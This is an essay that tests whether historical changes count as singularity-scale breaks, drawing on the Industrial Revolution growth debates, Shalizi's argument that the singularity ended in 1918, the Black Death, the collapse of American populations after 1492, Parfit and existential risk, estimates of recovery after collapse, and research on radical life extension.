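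Three themes are supposed to make the period distinctive: Western imperialism, the age of revolution and industrialization. Imperialism suffered a setback when most American colonies became independent, and surged only after about 1850. The age of revolution hardly touched Asia and most of Africa until later. Industrialization was by far the most important of the three, but for several decades it was mainly Western. Stearns finds, however, that the rise of nationalism and the campaigns against slavery and serfdom fit the usual dates better. On balance, he would extend the early modern period to the middle of the nineteenth century and begin a new one there, which continues today and is defined by the worldwide spread of industry and of changes that came with it, such as mass schooling.

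Stearns's first test, a version of reach, is that a change must affect most regions. This can put the date of a break a century later. By this test, the first steam-powered cotton mills were only a preliminary, and the break came when railways, telegraphs and schools reached Cuba, India and Japan. A historian who dates the break to the 1780s may agree with Stearns on all the facts but date it from the origin of the change rather than its arrival in most of the world.

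### How fast was the Industrial Revolution?

Economic historians disagree about how quickly industrialization happened even in Britain, where it began. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of national output that showed rapid growth from about 1780. Nick Crafts and Knick Harley revised these estimates sharply downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s.

| British growth, per cent a year | Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley |
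|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1780–1801 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Total output, 1801–1831 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Output per head, 1801–1831 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The differences look small but add up. Total output nearly quadrupled between 1780 and 1831 on the older figures, but grew about 2.4-fold on the revised ones. Output per head rose by about 60 per cent between 1801 and 1831 according to Deane and Cole, and by only about 16 per cent according to Crafts and Harley. A 16 per cent rise over thirty years is easy to miss, especially when harvests and wars make incomes fluctuate.

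Part of the argument was about how much weight to give cotton, which grew far faster than most industries. Suppose cotton output grows by 8 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. If cotton makes up a fifth of total output, the total grows by 2.4 per cent. If it makes up a twentieth, the total grows by 1.35 per cent.

The slower figures strengthened an older complaint about the name. The economic historian Rondo Cameron called "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer because it suggests abrupt change, whereas the changes were gradual and went well beyond industry. Stearns accepts that even in Britain in 1900, many people still lived in essentially pre-industrial conditions, which supports Cameron's view.

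Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson defended the term "industrial revolution" in 1992. They argued that national averages can easily hide a revolution, because they combine fast-changing regions such as Lancashire with places where little happened, and because they miss much of the work done by women and children. Averages also show little about how work was organised. Stearns has less patience with objections to the term, which he attributes to "fussy historians", and replies that by 1850 half of Britain's people lived in towns. Population growth also supports the term. England's population nearly doubled between 1780 and 1831, and in earlier centuries growth like that tended to push living standards down. This time they held steady or rose a little, so even very slow economic growth per head broke with the old pattern.

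Those who defend the Industrial Revolution as a break are right that things other than output per head can change quickly. A weaver who moved from a cottage to a mill could no longer set her own hours, regardless of what was happening to national income. But their evidence does not show that output per head rose as suddenly as older estimates suggested. The Industrial Revolution seems to have been fast for some trades and towns, slow for Britain as a whole, and slower still for the world.

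Sewell later doubted how well his kind of event describes such a process. By Mathieu's account, he admitted in 2008 that he had "recklessly" claimed his view of time was true everywhere, and noted that capitalism is repetitive, with its business cycles and endless accumulation. No single dramatic event began the Industrial Revolution, and it may be history's best example of the gradual kind of explanation, in which many ordinary causes add up to an extraordinary result.

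### A singularity that ended in 1918

In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity has already happened. He identified it as the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and said it "was over by the close of 1918". He describes the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it deserves a serious answer because he takes features that people expect of a future singularity and finds each of them in the nineteenth century.

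Technology grew exponentially, and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed in a disorienting way, from ecology to habits of mind. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced fusion with machines. The most original item on his list is the appearance of vast, inhuman systems that process information and control behaviour. He means the market and modern bureaucracy, which constantly calculate, keep expanding, and treat the people inside them as disposable.

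Shalizi's case is strongest on permanence and size. No industrial country has gone back to living by hand labour and horses, and all six of Muehlhauser's measures of well-being and power change sharply after 1800. But most of the change came after the date Shalizi gives for the end of the break. On Morris's index, the West gained about four fifths of its 2000 score during the twentieth century.

The number of people a change reaches raises the same difficulty. Stearns estimates that perhaps 20 per cent of the world's people took a direct part in industrialization in 1900, and 60 per cent in 2000. Many others had felt its effects through trade and conquest, but in 1918 most people still lived by farming. Stearns also considers the First World War a poor end point, because industrialization resumed afterwards and had barely started in many countries. Shalizi could reply that a break is over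 once the new pattern exists, and that the rest is only diffusion. That is a reasonable way to date an invention, but it works less well for a change in human affairs, because most people's way of life had yet to change.

The nineteenth century fails the stricter tests, which require a change in kind. Thomas More could have understood a railway or a ministry if someone had explained it to him. Factory workers served machines for twelve hours a day but remained human, so the change was not unprecedented in Simon's sense. Markets and bureaucracies come closest to Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up together with its users, since a market coordinates more knowledge than any person has. But Shalizi says these systems are not intelligent as we experience intelligence, so by his description they are not superhuman minds. His argument is better taken as a claim about effects than about causes,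 since someone can accept that industry changed the world as much as a singularity would without believing that a bureaucracy thinks.

The slow pace of the change is the largest obstacle. It took 168 years, from 1750 to 1918, which is about two long lifetimes, so nobody who remembered the world before it was alive at the end. DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, describes an even longer process, in which the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that people are likely to live by from now on.

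Change came much faster in countries that industrialized late. A woman born in Japan in 1850 grew up under a shogun, in a country almost closed to foreigners, where samurai carried two swords. She was about 22 when the government made schooling compulsory for girls as well as boys. If she lived to 68, she saw railways, cotton mills, an elected parliament and a navy that had defeated Russia's.

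## Whether mass death alone is enough

Japan's population grew throughout this upheaval. A great plague or war can instead kill much of a population but leave its fields, tools, laws and knowledge behind. Whether that could be a singularity-scale break depends largely on whether the loss is permanent, because a population can grow back.

A loss can be permanent in several ways. The population may never recover. It may recover in number while the old way of life does not, so that the new population speaks other languages and obeys other rulers. Or the survivors may lose the ability to rebuild. People usually remember one historical catastrophe as a terrible shock and another as the end of a world, even though each killed roughly a tenth of humanity.

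### The Black Death

The plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and spread across Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed about 40 per cent of Europeans. The toll was around half in Italy and 55 per cent in England, but only 20 to 35 per cent in the Low Countries and central Europe. Since the disease left land, buildings and livestock untouched, the survivors had more of all three per person.

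Economists disagree about how such a loss should affect incomes. On the Malthusian view, incomes rise because each person has more land. On the Smithian view, incomes fall because markets shrink and people specialise less. Both effects appeared. In northern Italy, wages and output per head rose together over the next fifty years, while in Spain, which already had plenty of land, output per head fell. English wages first fell by about 20 per cent because prices jumped and a new law held pay down. Wages then rose for about a century, but output per head rose much less.

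The clearest lasting change was the end of serfdom in western Europe. Serfs, who owed their lord labour and could not freely leave, made up about half of England's population in 1300, 35 per cent in 1400 and almost none by 1500. Lords as a group wanted low wages, but each did better by paying the going rate than by leaving his fields empty, and peasants moved to whoever paid. In eastern Europe, where peasants had fewer towns to escape to, lords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500. Egyptian farming depended on irrigation works, which decayed because too few people were left to maintain them. Harvests shrank and wages in Cairo fell. We can therefore infer rather little from the number of deaths about what kind of society the survivors will live in.

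In *Pandemics and Cities*, also from 2020, the same three economists found that European cities on average regained their old populations within two centuries. But the cities drew migrants from the countryside, so the overall population recovered more slowly. England had only about 3 million people in 1500, down from 5 million in 1300, and more than 1,300 of its villages had disappeared. Plague kept returning for two and a half centuries. The population eventually recovered, though, and most of the new people were descendants of the survivors, with the same languages and church.

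Scholars still dispute how much the plague changed in the long run. The economist Oded Galor treats the survivors' gain as temporary, since incomes stayed high for two centuries and then fell back as the population grew. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth think the gain lasted longer. In their model, richer survivors bought more goods made in towns, and the towns were so unhealthy that the population recovered slowly, which kept incomes up. Jedwab and colleagues found some support for this in 15 European countries, where higher mortality went with a larger rise in the share of people living in towns by 1750. But the average rise was only 5 percentage points in 450 years, compared with 25 points between 1750 and 1910. Some of the supposed effects also began before the plague. Poorer people in England, for example, were already marrying late a century before it arrived.

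If the plague did help to bring about industry four hundred years later, it was an important cause of a break in history. That would not make the plague itself a break of the same size, because a cause can be much smaller than its effect.

### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) collected 119 published regional estimates and added them up in every possible combination, taking one for each region. The median total was 60.5 million people, and half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. By 1600 about 6 million people remained, a fall of 90 per cent.

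The World Economic Forum's *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019) puts the population loss in the Americas at about a tenth of the world's population and calls it the largest mortality event in history relative to the number of people alive. Jedwab and colleagues describe the Black Death as the largest epidemic by the same measure. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7 per cent of the world's population, and estimates for the Americas vary so widely that the two events are too close to rank. The American figure is also the difference between two population totals, not a count of deaths. Everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, so the figure includes people who were never born because others died before having them.

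Plague was one disease, while the Americas suffered many, one after another. If each new disease kills 30 per cent of the people it finds, then after n diseases

share of people left = 0.7ⁿ

One disease leaves 70 per cent of the population alive, and eight leave only 6 per cent. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases and add that war, slavery and hunger made them deadlier. The table shows their figures for the regions with the best records.

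| Region | Before contact | Lowest point | Date of lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 300,000 to 500,000 | 22,000 | 1570 |
| Inca heartland (Peru and Bolivia) | 9 million | 670,000 | about 1620 |
| Mexico | about 20 million | 1.5 million | 1650 |
| Central America | about 6 million | 540,000 | 1650 |
| United States and Canada | 2.8 to 5.7 million | 490,000 | 1930s |

Estimates of the population of the Americas before European contact are very uncertain, ranging for Mexico alone from under 3 million to over 52 million, but even cautious ones imply enormous losses. In central Mexico the population fell to 2.7 million within fifty years, so one person could have lived through most of the collapse. Across both continents the collapse took longer than a lifetime and had no single moment of disaster, much like the slow die-off in William Gibson's novel *The Peripheral*.

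The population of the Americas reached 60 million again at some point in the nineteenth century, but a great many of those people were descendants of Europeans and enslaved Africans. The Aztec and Inca states and their official religions never returned. About 56 million hectares of farmland, roughly the area of France, had gone back to forest and other wild growth. A population graph would show a complete recovery even though most of what had been there was destroyed.

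Survivors of the Black Death in Europe inherited what the dead had left, while in the Americas much of the dead's property went to newcomers who also ruled the survivors. This is probably the main reason people judge the two events so differently, though the Americas also lost a far larger share of their people, 90 per cent compared with Europe's 40. The two explanations are hard to separate because no society has lost nine tenths of its people to disease and then had a few centuries of peace to recover.

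The judgement also depends on whose world one means. *How Colonization of the Americas Killed 90 Percent of Their Indigenous People* (YES! Magazine, 2019) argues that the invasion changed everything on the planet. That is true of the Caribbean, but a Chinese farmer in 1600 still lived under the dynasty that had ruled in 1492, and might have noticed only a new crop, the sweet potato. Some American peoples also survived, and millions of people still speak Quechua and Mayan languages. The Black Death ended some communities' worlds completely. At least 363 European towns had a Jewish community when the plague arrived, and Christians who blamed the Jews for it killed or expelled about half of those communities.

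### A nick in the line

In his 2007 talk on futures without a singularity, Vinge drew human history as a line on a graph of technology against population, leaving out time so that tens of thousands of years would appear at once. The line climbs steadily, and he remarked that even the Black Death makes "barely a nick" in it.

If the population axis runs from 5 million people, the number before farming, to 6.6 billion, the number in 2007, the Black Death's toll of about 40 million covers 0.6 per cent of the graph's width on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, a loss of a tenth of the population covers about 1.5 per cent of the width, and a loss of three quarters covers almost a fifth.

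The population collapse in the Americas might not show up on the diagram, which plots only the world's total population and a single level of technology. The collapse was spread over a century when the population of the rest of the world was growing, so births on other continents may have offset the deaths and kept the global total from falling.

The graph also shows every fall in population the same way. In a scenario that Vinge calls the Golden Age, people have fewer children and the population declines peacefully until everyone has a high standard of living. This moves the line to the left, just as a plague would. Because the graph has no time axis, a recovery that took fifty years also looks the same as one that took five thousand.

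Vinge thought another scenario, which he called the Wheel of Time, was much more plausible. In it, disasters eventually bring civilisation down, people rebuild, and it falls again. He asked how many people and how much technology would be lost in each cycle, and how long each would last. He admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst could kill everyone, and added that people have only one history to learn from.

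If civilisation repeatedly collapsed and recovered, no single collapse would be permanent, but the cycle would end the long accumulation of knowledge and people. Bostrom doubts that the cycle could continue forever, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone, and every civilisation would have to fail to prevent it. He expects the cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilisation or a posthuman condition.

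### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

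If only deaths count, Parfit is plainly wrong. With today's population, the first war would kill 8.2 billion people, and the second would kill only 83 million more. But Parfit also counted the future that would be lost. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Survivors of the first war could have descendants who continue this history, but the second war would leave no survivors. If 10 billion people lived in each century for even a million years, the existence of 100 trillion people would depend on the last 1 per cent surviving.

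Parfit gave two different reasons to care about human extinction, in answer to the objection that people who never exist cannot lose anything. People who want as much happiness as possible will mind the loss of so many happy lives, while those who care more about the sciences, the arts or moral progress will mind that these would end when they had barely started. The second reason does not require believing that the unborn have been wronged, but it does require caring about achievements that nobody alive will see.

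Parfit ranked the outcomes by how bad they are, not by how sharply they break with the past. For the 1 per cent who survived the first war, hardly anything would continue as before. His argument also assumes that these survivors could recover. If they would die out within a few generations anyway, the two wars would differ very little. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that people who accept Parfit's reasoning therefore have a practical interest in what would happen after a collapse.

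Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster depends on whether recovery is possible. Such a disaster either annihilates intelligent life that began on Earth or causes the "permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential for future desirable development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He names three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse from which people can never recover, and a terrible form of society from which they can never escape.

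On these definitions, mass death is neither necessary nor sufficient. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if it killed nobody, while a plague that killed 95 per cent of humanity would not if the survivors rebuilt civilisation. Bostrom calls a global collapse from which people can recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he adds that perhaps we should regard both recoverable and permanent disasters as unimaginably bad. He also points out that every collapse so far has been local, and that other advanced societies carried on. By this standard, the destruction of indigenous societies in the Americas was a setback, because the standard considers humanity as a whole. It is therefore of little use for understanding what happened to a particular people, such as the Aztecs.

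### Would the survivors recover?

To return to their old numbers, survivors only need enough births and enough time. If the population grows at a steady rate r,

years to recover = ln(1 ÷ share surviving) ÷ r

If a population grows at 1 per cent a year, it recovers from losing half its people in about 70 years, and from losing 99.99 per cent in about 920. The second recovery starts from a share of survivors five thousand times smaller but takes only about thirteen times as long. At 0.1 per cent a year, which is closer to the growth rate of farming societies, each recovery takes about ten times as long. These figures hold only if the survivors do not die out and can feed as many people as before.

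Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, estimated the chance that everyone would die within about a generation after population losses of different sizes. The last column applies the formula above.

| Share killed | Other damage | Survivors | Chance of extinction | Years to regain numbers at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly low | 70 |
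| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very low | 230 |
| 99.99% | The same, with biological weapons as well | 800,000 | Fairly low | 920 |

She expects extinction to become more likely than not only when between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left, mainly because a few hundred to a thousand people may be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors could live for years on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm and fish. She concedes that people often die in places they do not understand, as the Franklin expedition did in the Arctic while the Inuit nearby lived well. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, many of whom already know how to feed themselves.

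The other part of her argument is that scattered groups would not all fail together. If there are n groups, and each has the same independent chance q of dying out, then

chance that all die out = qⁿ

If 800,000 survivors form 800 groups of a thousand, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that they all die out is about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead form 80 groups of ten thousand, with the same odds for each group, that chance rises to 45 per cent.

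These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a cold period long and severe enough to kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, no matter how many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would raise her figures, and says her section on natural disasters rests on about an hour's work.

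One commenter on her article thought she was too pessimistic about the loss of half the population, since half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. The commenter cited the Black Death and smallpox in the Americas as plagues whose survivors still had enough to eat. The American example is doubtful, since Koch and colleagues list famines among the consequences of the epidemics, which left too few healthy people to work the fields. Another commenter thought fear of infection would keep people away from essential jobs, so industry might collapse even with enough workers alive to run it. Desperate survivors might then hunt and gather so much that they wiped out the plants and animals they needed.

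Staying alive is easier than rebuilding industry. In a later draft, Rodriguez supposed that survivors had lost even farming and had to redevelop everything from there. Several peoples invented farming independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so she expects others would do so again. Industry is a harder case because it arose only once. Rome and Song-dynasty China may have come close, but nobody knows whether they were unlucky or lacked something essential. She guessed that survivors, helped by the remaining books, metal and machines, would take between 100 and 3,700 years to recover, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions, and put their odds of success between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

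Those odds are much less reassuring than they look. She calculated them from the risk that a natural disaster would kill everyone during the rebuilding, so they assume that people would eventually succeed if nothing killed them first, which is in doubt. When she published the draft more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

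Florian Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse*, reached a figure of about 5,000 years by adding up the typical length of each stage in the past:

- about 2,000 years from foraging to established farming
- about 2,500 years from early farming to a complex society without industry
- about 500 years from there to a rich industrial country

His range is 3,400 to 8,500 years. Since he took these times from societies that completed each stage, they show how long success takes and not how likely it is. Jehn is fairly confident only about the middle stage, which many societies have gone through independently. Modern humans existed for most of 200,000 years before any of them farmed, and a second industrial revolution would have to manage without the coal and metals that were easiest to reach, because we have already used them. (Rodriguez is more hopeful about metal, since the ruins would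 be full of it.)

### How many deaths, and for how long

The standards in this field demand very different losses.

| Standard | How many must die | How long the effect must last |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting transformation of some structure, as Sewell requires | No minimum; 40 per cent of Europe helped to end serfdom in the west | The old structure does not return |
| Serious threat to the gains from industry, for Muehlhauser | 15 per cent of humanity within thirty years | No set time |
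| Large setback on the graph of technology and population | Most of humanity, or enough people for technology to be lost | No set time |
| End of a people's world, as in much of the Americas | About 90 per cent, together with conquest | The people never regain their states or most of their land |
| Existential catastrophe | Everyone, or any number if recovery becomes impossible | Forever |

The last of these is too strict as a test of whether a break is singularity-scale. If survivors needed 5,000 years to regain industry, about as long as writing has existed, they would be starting a civilisation of their own and might know as little about us as we know about the builders of Stonehenge. Human affairs as we know them would have ended, even though humanity had kept its potential. A break is large enough if the earlier pattern does not return, whether or not people one day build something equally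 advanced.

On that test, mass death alone can be enough. A worldwide loss of 90 per cent that also ended industry would almost certainly qualify. The loss of half of humanity with farms, schools and power stations intact probably would not, since medieval Europe lost nearly as large a share and kept its languages, its religion and most of its kingdoms. Modern economies may be more fragile, though. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect economic collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working, but she found no published source for this. The death of three quarters of humanity, as in the combined case, falls between the two, and no recorded society has lost that share of its people without either invaders to take over its land or neighbours to help it recover.

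## Whether very long life for a few is enough

A population's life expectancy can rise by decades without anyone living longer than the oldest people already did. Suppose half of all babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 80. Life expectancy is the average, 40. If doctors save the babies, it doubles, but people still die at 80. Much of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy was of this kind. A life of several centuries, which the combined case gives to a small minority, would need changes in the body that no doctor has yet produced.

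### Four kinds of longer life

World life expectancy more than doubled between 1900 and 2021, when it reached 71, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But the longest life on record is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122. In *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025) found that the death rates of different populations converge in old age. In industrialised countries they converge between the ages of 95 and 100, close to estimates from more than thirty years ago.

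Slowed ageing would raise both average and maximum lifespan. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. If ageing ran at half speed, the risk would double about every sixteen years, and a 94-year-old would face 16 times the risk of a 30-year-old instead of 256 times. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, drugs and genetic changes raise maximum lifespan in animals, and that doctors had not yet used such treatments against ageing in people.

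With indefinite life, the risk would not rise with age at all. One name for this state, discussed in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, is "medical immortality": neither disease nor age could kill people, though accidents and murderers still could. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, calculated how long such people would live. If the yearly risk of death stays at λ, then after t years

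share still alive = e^(−λt)

and half have died when t = ln 2 ÷ λ. A Swiss person of 30 runs a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year, which gives a median life of 1,759 years.

They then put back a single cause of ageing, the random mutations that build up in the body's cells. Brain cells and heart muscle cells do not divide, so the body does not replace the ones that mutations kill. If these cells die at a yearly rate μ, and the organ fails once only a share c of them is left,

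years until failure = ln(1 ÷ c) ÷ μ

| What can still kill people | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| The risks of a Swiss 8-year-old, at every age | 10,395 |
| The risks of a Swiss 20-year-old, at every age | 1,992 |
| The risks of a Swiss 30-year-old, at every age | 1,759 |
| The risks of a Swiss 30-year-old, plus mutations | 146 to 194 |

If the model is right, a treatment that stopped every other process of ageing would only about double present lifespans, leaving them well short of Bostrom's 500-year threshold. But Efimov and colleagues deliberately left out large-scale cell replacement, which some researchers hope to achieve, so their limit applies to treatments that don't replace lost brain and heart cells.

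### Three years a decade

The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy must slow. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and three colleagues defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade. Rich countries sustained roughly that pace for most of the twentieth century.

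Olshansky's definition of radical life extension sets a much lower bar than the phrase suggests. A country with a life expectancy of 84 that gained 0.3 years every year would need nearly 1,400 years to reach 500. It could therefore meet the definition for a century without anyone there living a very long life in the sense that matters here.

Even so, the longest-lived countries have not met the threshold of 0.3 years of added life expectancy a year. Olshansky's team examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, together with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that progress slowed in almost all of them, except South Korea and Hong Kong. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* gives the average gain as six and a half years,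 whereas 0.3 years a year would have added nearly nine. About 5 per cent of girls and 2 per cent of boys born recently in these places can expect to reach 100.

The replies accept most of this. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey agrees that without a breakthrough against ageing, lives will lengthen by at most another decade. He objects that the title calls such breakthroughs implausible but the article doesn't explain why. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, similarly argues in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that nobody was trying to slow ageing in those years, so the record cannot show whether it is possible. Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". The data are good evidence that ordinary medicine will not produce very long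 lives, but they provide almost no evidence about treatments that do not yet exist.

Later studies disagree about how general the slowdown is. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, depending on which of six methods is used, and no generation is forecast to live to 100 on average. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, who now die so rarely that preventing more of their deaths would add little to life expectancy.

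Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of western Europe and found that life expectancy rose more steadily where it was already highest. Men in those regions gained 90 days of life expectancy a year in the 1990s and still gained 77 in the 2010s. Men in the regions with the lowest life expectancy gained 129 days a year in the 1990s, more than the 110 that Olshansky's definition requires. Many of those regions were in eastern Germany, soon after reunification, and their inhabitants were catching up with the life expectancy of other Europeans.

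### Mice, an eye injection and some forecasts

At least three diets, five single-gene mutations and eight drugs can slow ageing in mice, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*. The effects are useful but modest. *Metformin, SGLT2 Inhibitors, and Intermittent Fasting* reports that canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the median life of male mice by 14 per cent, but not of females. The same percentage would take a human life of 80 years to 91. Semaglutide, which millions of people already take for diabetes or to lose weight, slowed ageing and lengthened life in female mice treated late in life, according to Feng, Barthez and colleagues (2026) in *Late-life semaglutide treatment slows ageing and extends lifespan in female mice*.

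Evidence in people is much thinner. Metformin, another diabetes drug, did not improve physical function or frailty in recent randomised trials, according to *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*. Researchers also cannot wait for their subjects to die of old age, as *Healthy life extension* points out, so they have to measure something else, such as frailty or the onset of several diseases, and hope it predicts lifespan.

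The most ambitious approach is cellular reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. In April 2026 a doctor in California injected a reprogramming treatment into the eye of a man with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). In October the company behind the trial, Life Biosciences (2026), announced that the first three patients had tolerated the treatment for eight weeks and that two of them could detect fainter light. Newsbeast reports that James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist outside the trial, called this exciting but suggested that the treatment might only have strengthened the signals from surviving cells. Everyone involved also knew which treatment the patients were getting, and better sight in one eye does not show whether a patient will live longer.

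Some forecasters expect far more. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair, who later helped to invent the eye treatment, said that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30 per cent. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposes life extension, replied that modest successes tend to lead to large ones. De Grey agreed with Kass, arguing that people need not wait for a complete cure if each treatment keeps them alive until a better one arrives. They reach escape velocity when their remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year every year, which is over three times the pace that Olshansky calls radical.

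De Grey forecasts that some people alive today will live to 1,000. Kurzweil forecast in his 2024 book that the best-informed and most diligent people would reach escape velocity around 2030. The biologist Steven Austad made a more cautious forecast in 2000, when he bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. He and Olshansky agreed that this would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of the century. None of these forecasts follows from the results in mice, where no drug has come close to producing the gains that escape velocity requires.

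### When the singularity meant immortality

The physician Terry Grossman treated long life as the singularity itself. In *The Transhuman Singularity* (2001), an essay for Kurzweil's website, he wrote that he used the word differently from Vinge, to mean the moment when humans "cross over the line and become immortal". He ranked that day with the beginning of life on Earth. Grossman credited Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising this meaning, but that seems mistaken, since the novel's travellers skip forward in time, find that nearly everyone else has vanished, and argue about why.

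Grossman expected people to become immortal by copying their minds into computers, so his usage is closer to other accounts of the singularity than it first appears. He also repeated some confident predictions, including that implantable artificial lungs and kidneys would be available by 2015, which they were not. He cited Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that between 2072 and 2099 "life expectancy" would stop being a useful term for intelligent beings.

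Would immortality deserve the name without the computers? If everyone had it, probably. In a population of constant size,

births per year = population ÷ life expectancy

A stable population of 8.3 billion with a life expectancy of 500 years would have about 17 million births a year, an eighth of the present number, and fewer than 4 per cent of people would be under 18. If people instead kept having 130 million babies a year and hardly anyone died, the population would grow by 6.5 billion in fifty years. In either case, people who remembered the old world would see childhood, inheritance and retirement change almost beyond recognition. The doubling of life expectancy since 1900 had no such effect, because most people still grew up, worked, aged and died in that order, and more people lived long enough to reach every stage.

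Nobody knows how people would think after centuries of good health. As Vinge wrote in his 2007 talk, "we have no idea what young very old people are like", because the old people we know are also frail and near death. He rejected the common fear that very long-lived people would deaden society. He suggested that the earliest humans may have gained a great deal from having a few members aged between 35 and 65, and that people several centuries old might be as valuable. They would remember the distant past, and anyone who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to care what the world was like by then. That motive is plausible, but it could be limited to private interests, such as preserving a family estate.

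In his replies to the comments that Hanson collected in 1998, Vinge added that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand. He thought he would have to become something much greater to live a million. On this view, a long enough life requires the greater intelligence that he considered the essence of a singularity, but only at ages far beyond those in the combined case.

### If only some people can have it

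Rich people already live longer. By 2014 the richest 1 per cent of American women lived to 89 on average, 10 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, and the richest 1 per cent of men lived to 87, almost 15 years longer than the poorest, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*. The gaps in England are 7.7 years for women and 9.4 for men. Despite these gaps, rich and poor people still expect their lives to follow roughly the same course. Marriage, work and saving would have very little in common for someone who will live to 80 and someone who will live to 800. Grossman foresaw the "ultimate caste system", in which some people are born immortal and others are not.

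In *New Methuselahs* (2018), the philosopher John K. Davis considers whether unequal access to life-extending treatment would be a reason to ban it. He accepts that unequal access would hurt those who had to go without, since death at 80 seems worse beside a neighbour who will live for centuries. But a ban would not give them any extra years, and it would take many years from the people who could have had the treatment. He therefore rejects a ban and wants governments to widen access.

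Suppose, to illustrate his comparison, that 10 people in 1,000 each gain 700 years, for a total of 7,000 years. On this reckoning, a ban would be worthwhile only if each of the other 990 suffered distress as bad as losing about seven years of life. Envy alone is unlikely to be that bad. The result could be different if the long-lived also used their extra time to take land, jobs or political power from everyone else.

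Harari is more worried about power. In *Homo Deus*, he argues that twentieth-century medicine tried to heal the sick, which tends towards equality because it aims to bring everyone up to a common standard of health. Upgrading the healthy has no such standard, so those who can pay may always want to be ahead of others. He also thinks governments spread vaccines and hospitals partly because they needed millions of fit soldiers and workers. If machines replace them, rulers may see less reason to keep most people healthy, and a small elite could upgrade itself well beyond everyone else.

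The usual reply is that expensive treatments become cheap. In 2000 a year's supply of HIV drugs cost more than $10,000, and within a year an Indian company was offering it for about $350. Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and other billionaires have put money into reprogramming, but investors usually earn more by selling a medicine to millions of people than by keeping it for themselves. If an existing drug such as semaglutide turned out to slow human ageing, a small elite could hardly keep it from everyone else.

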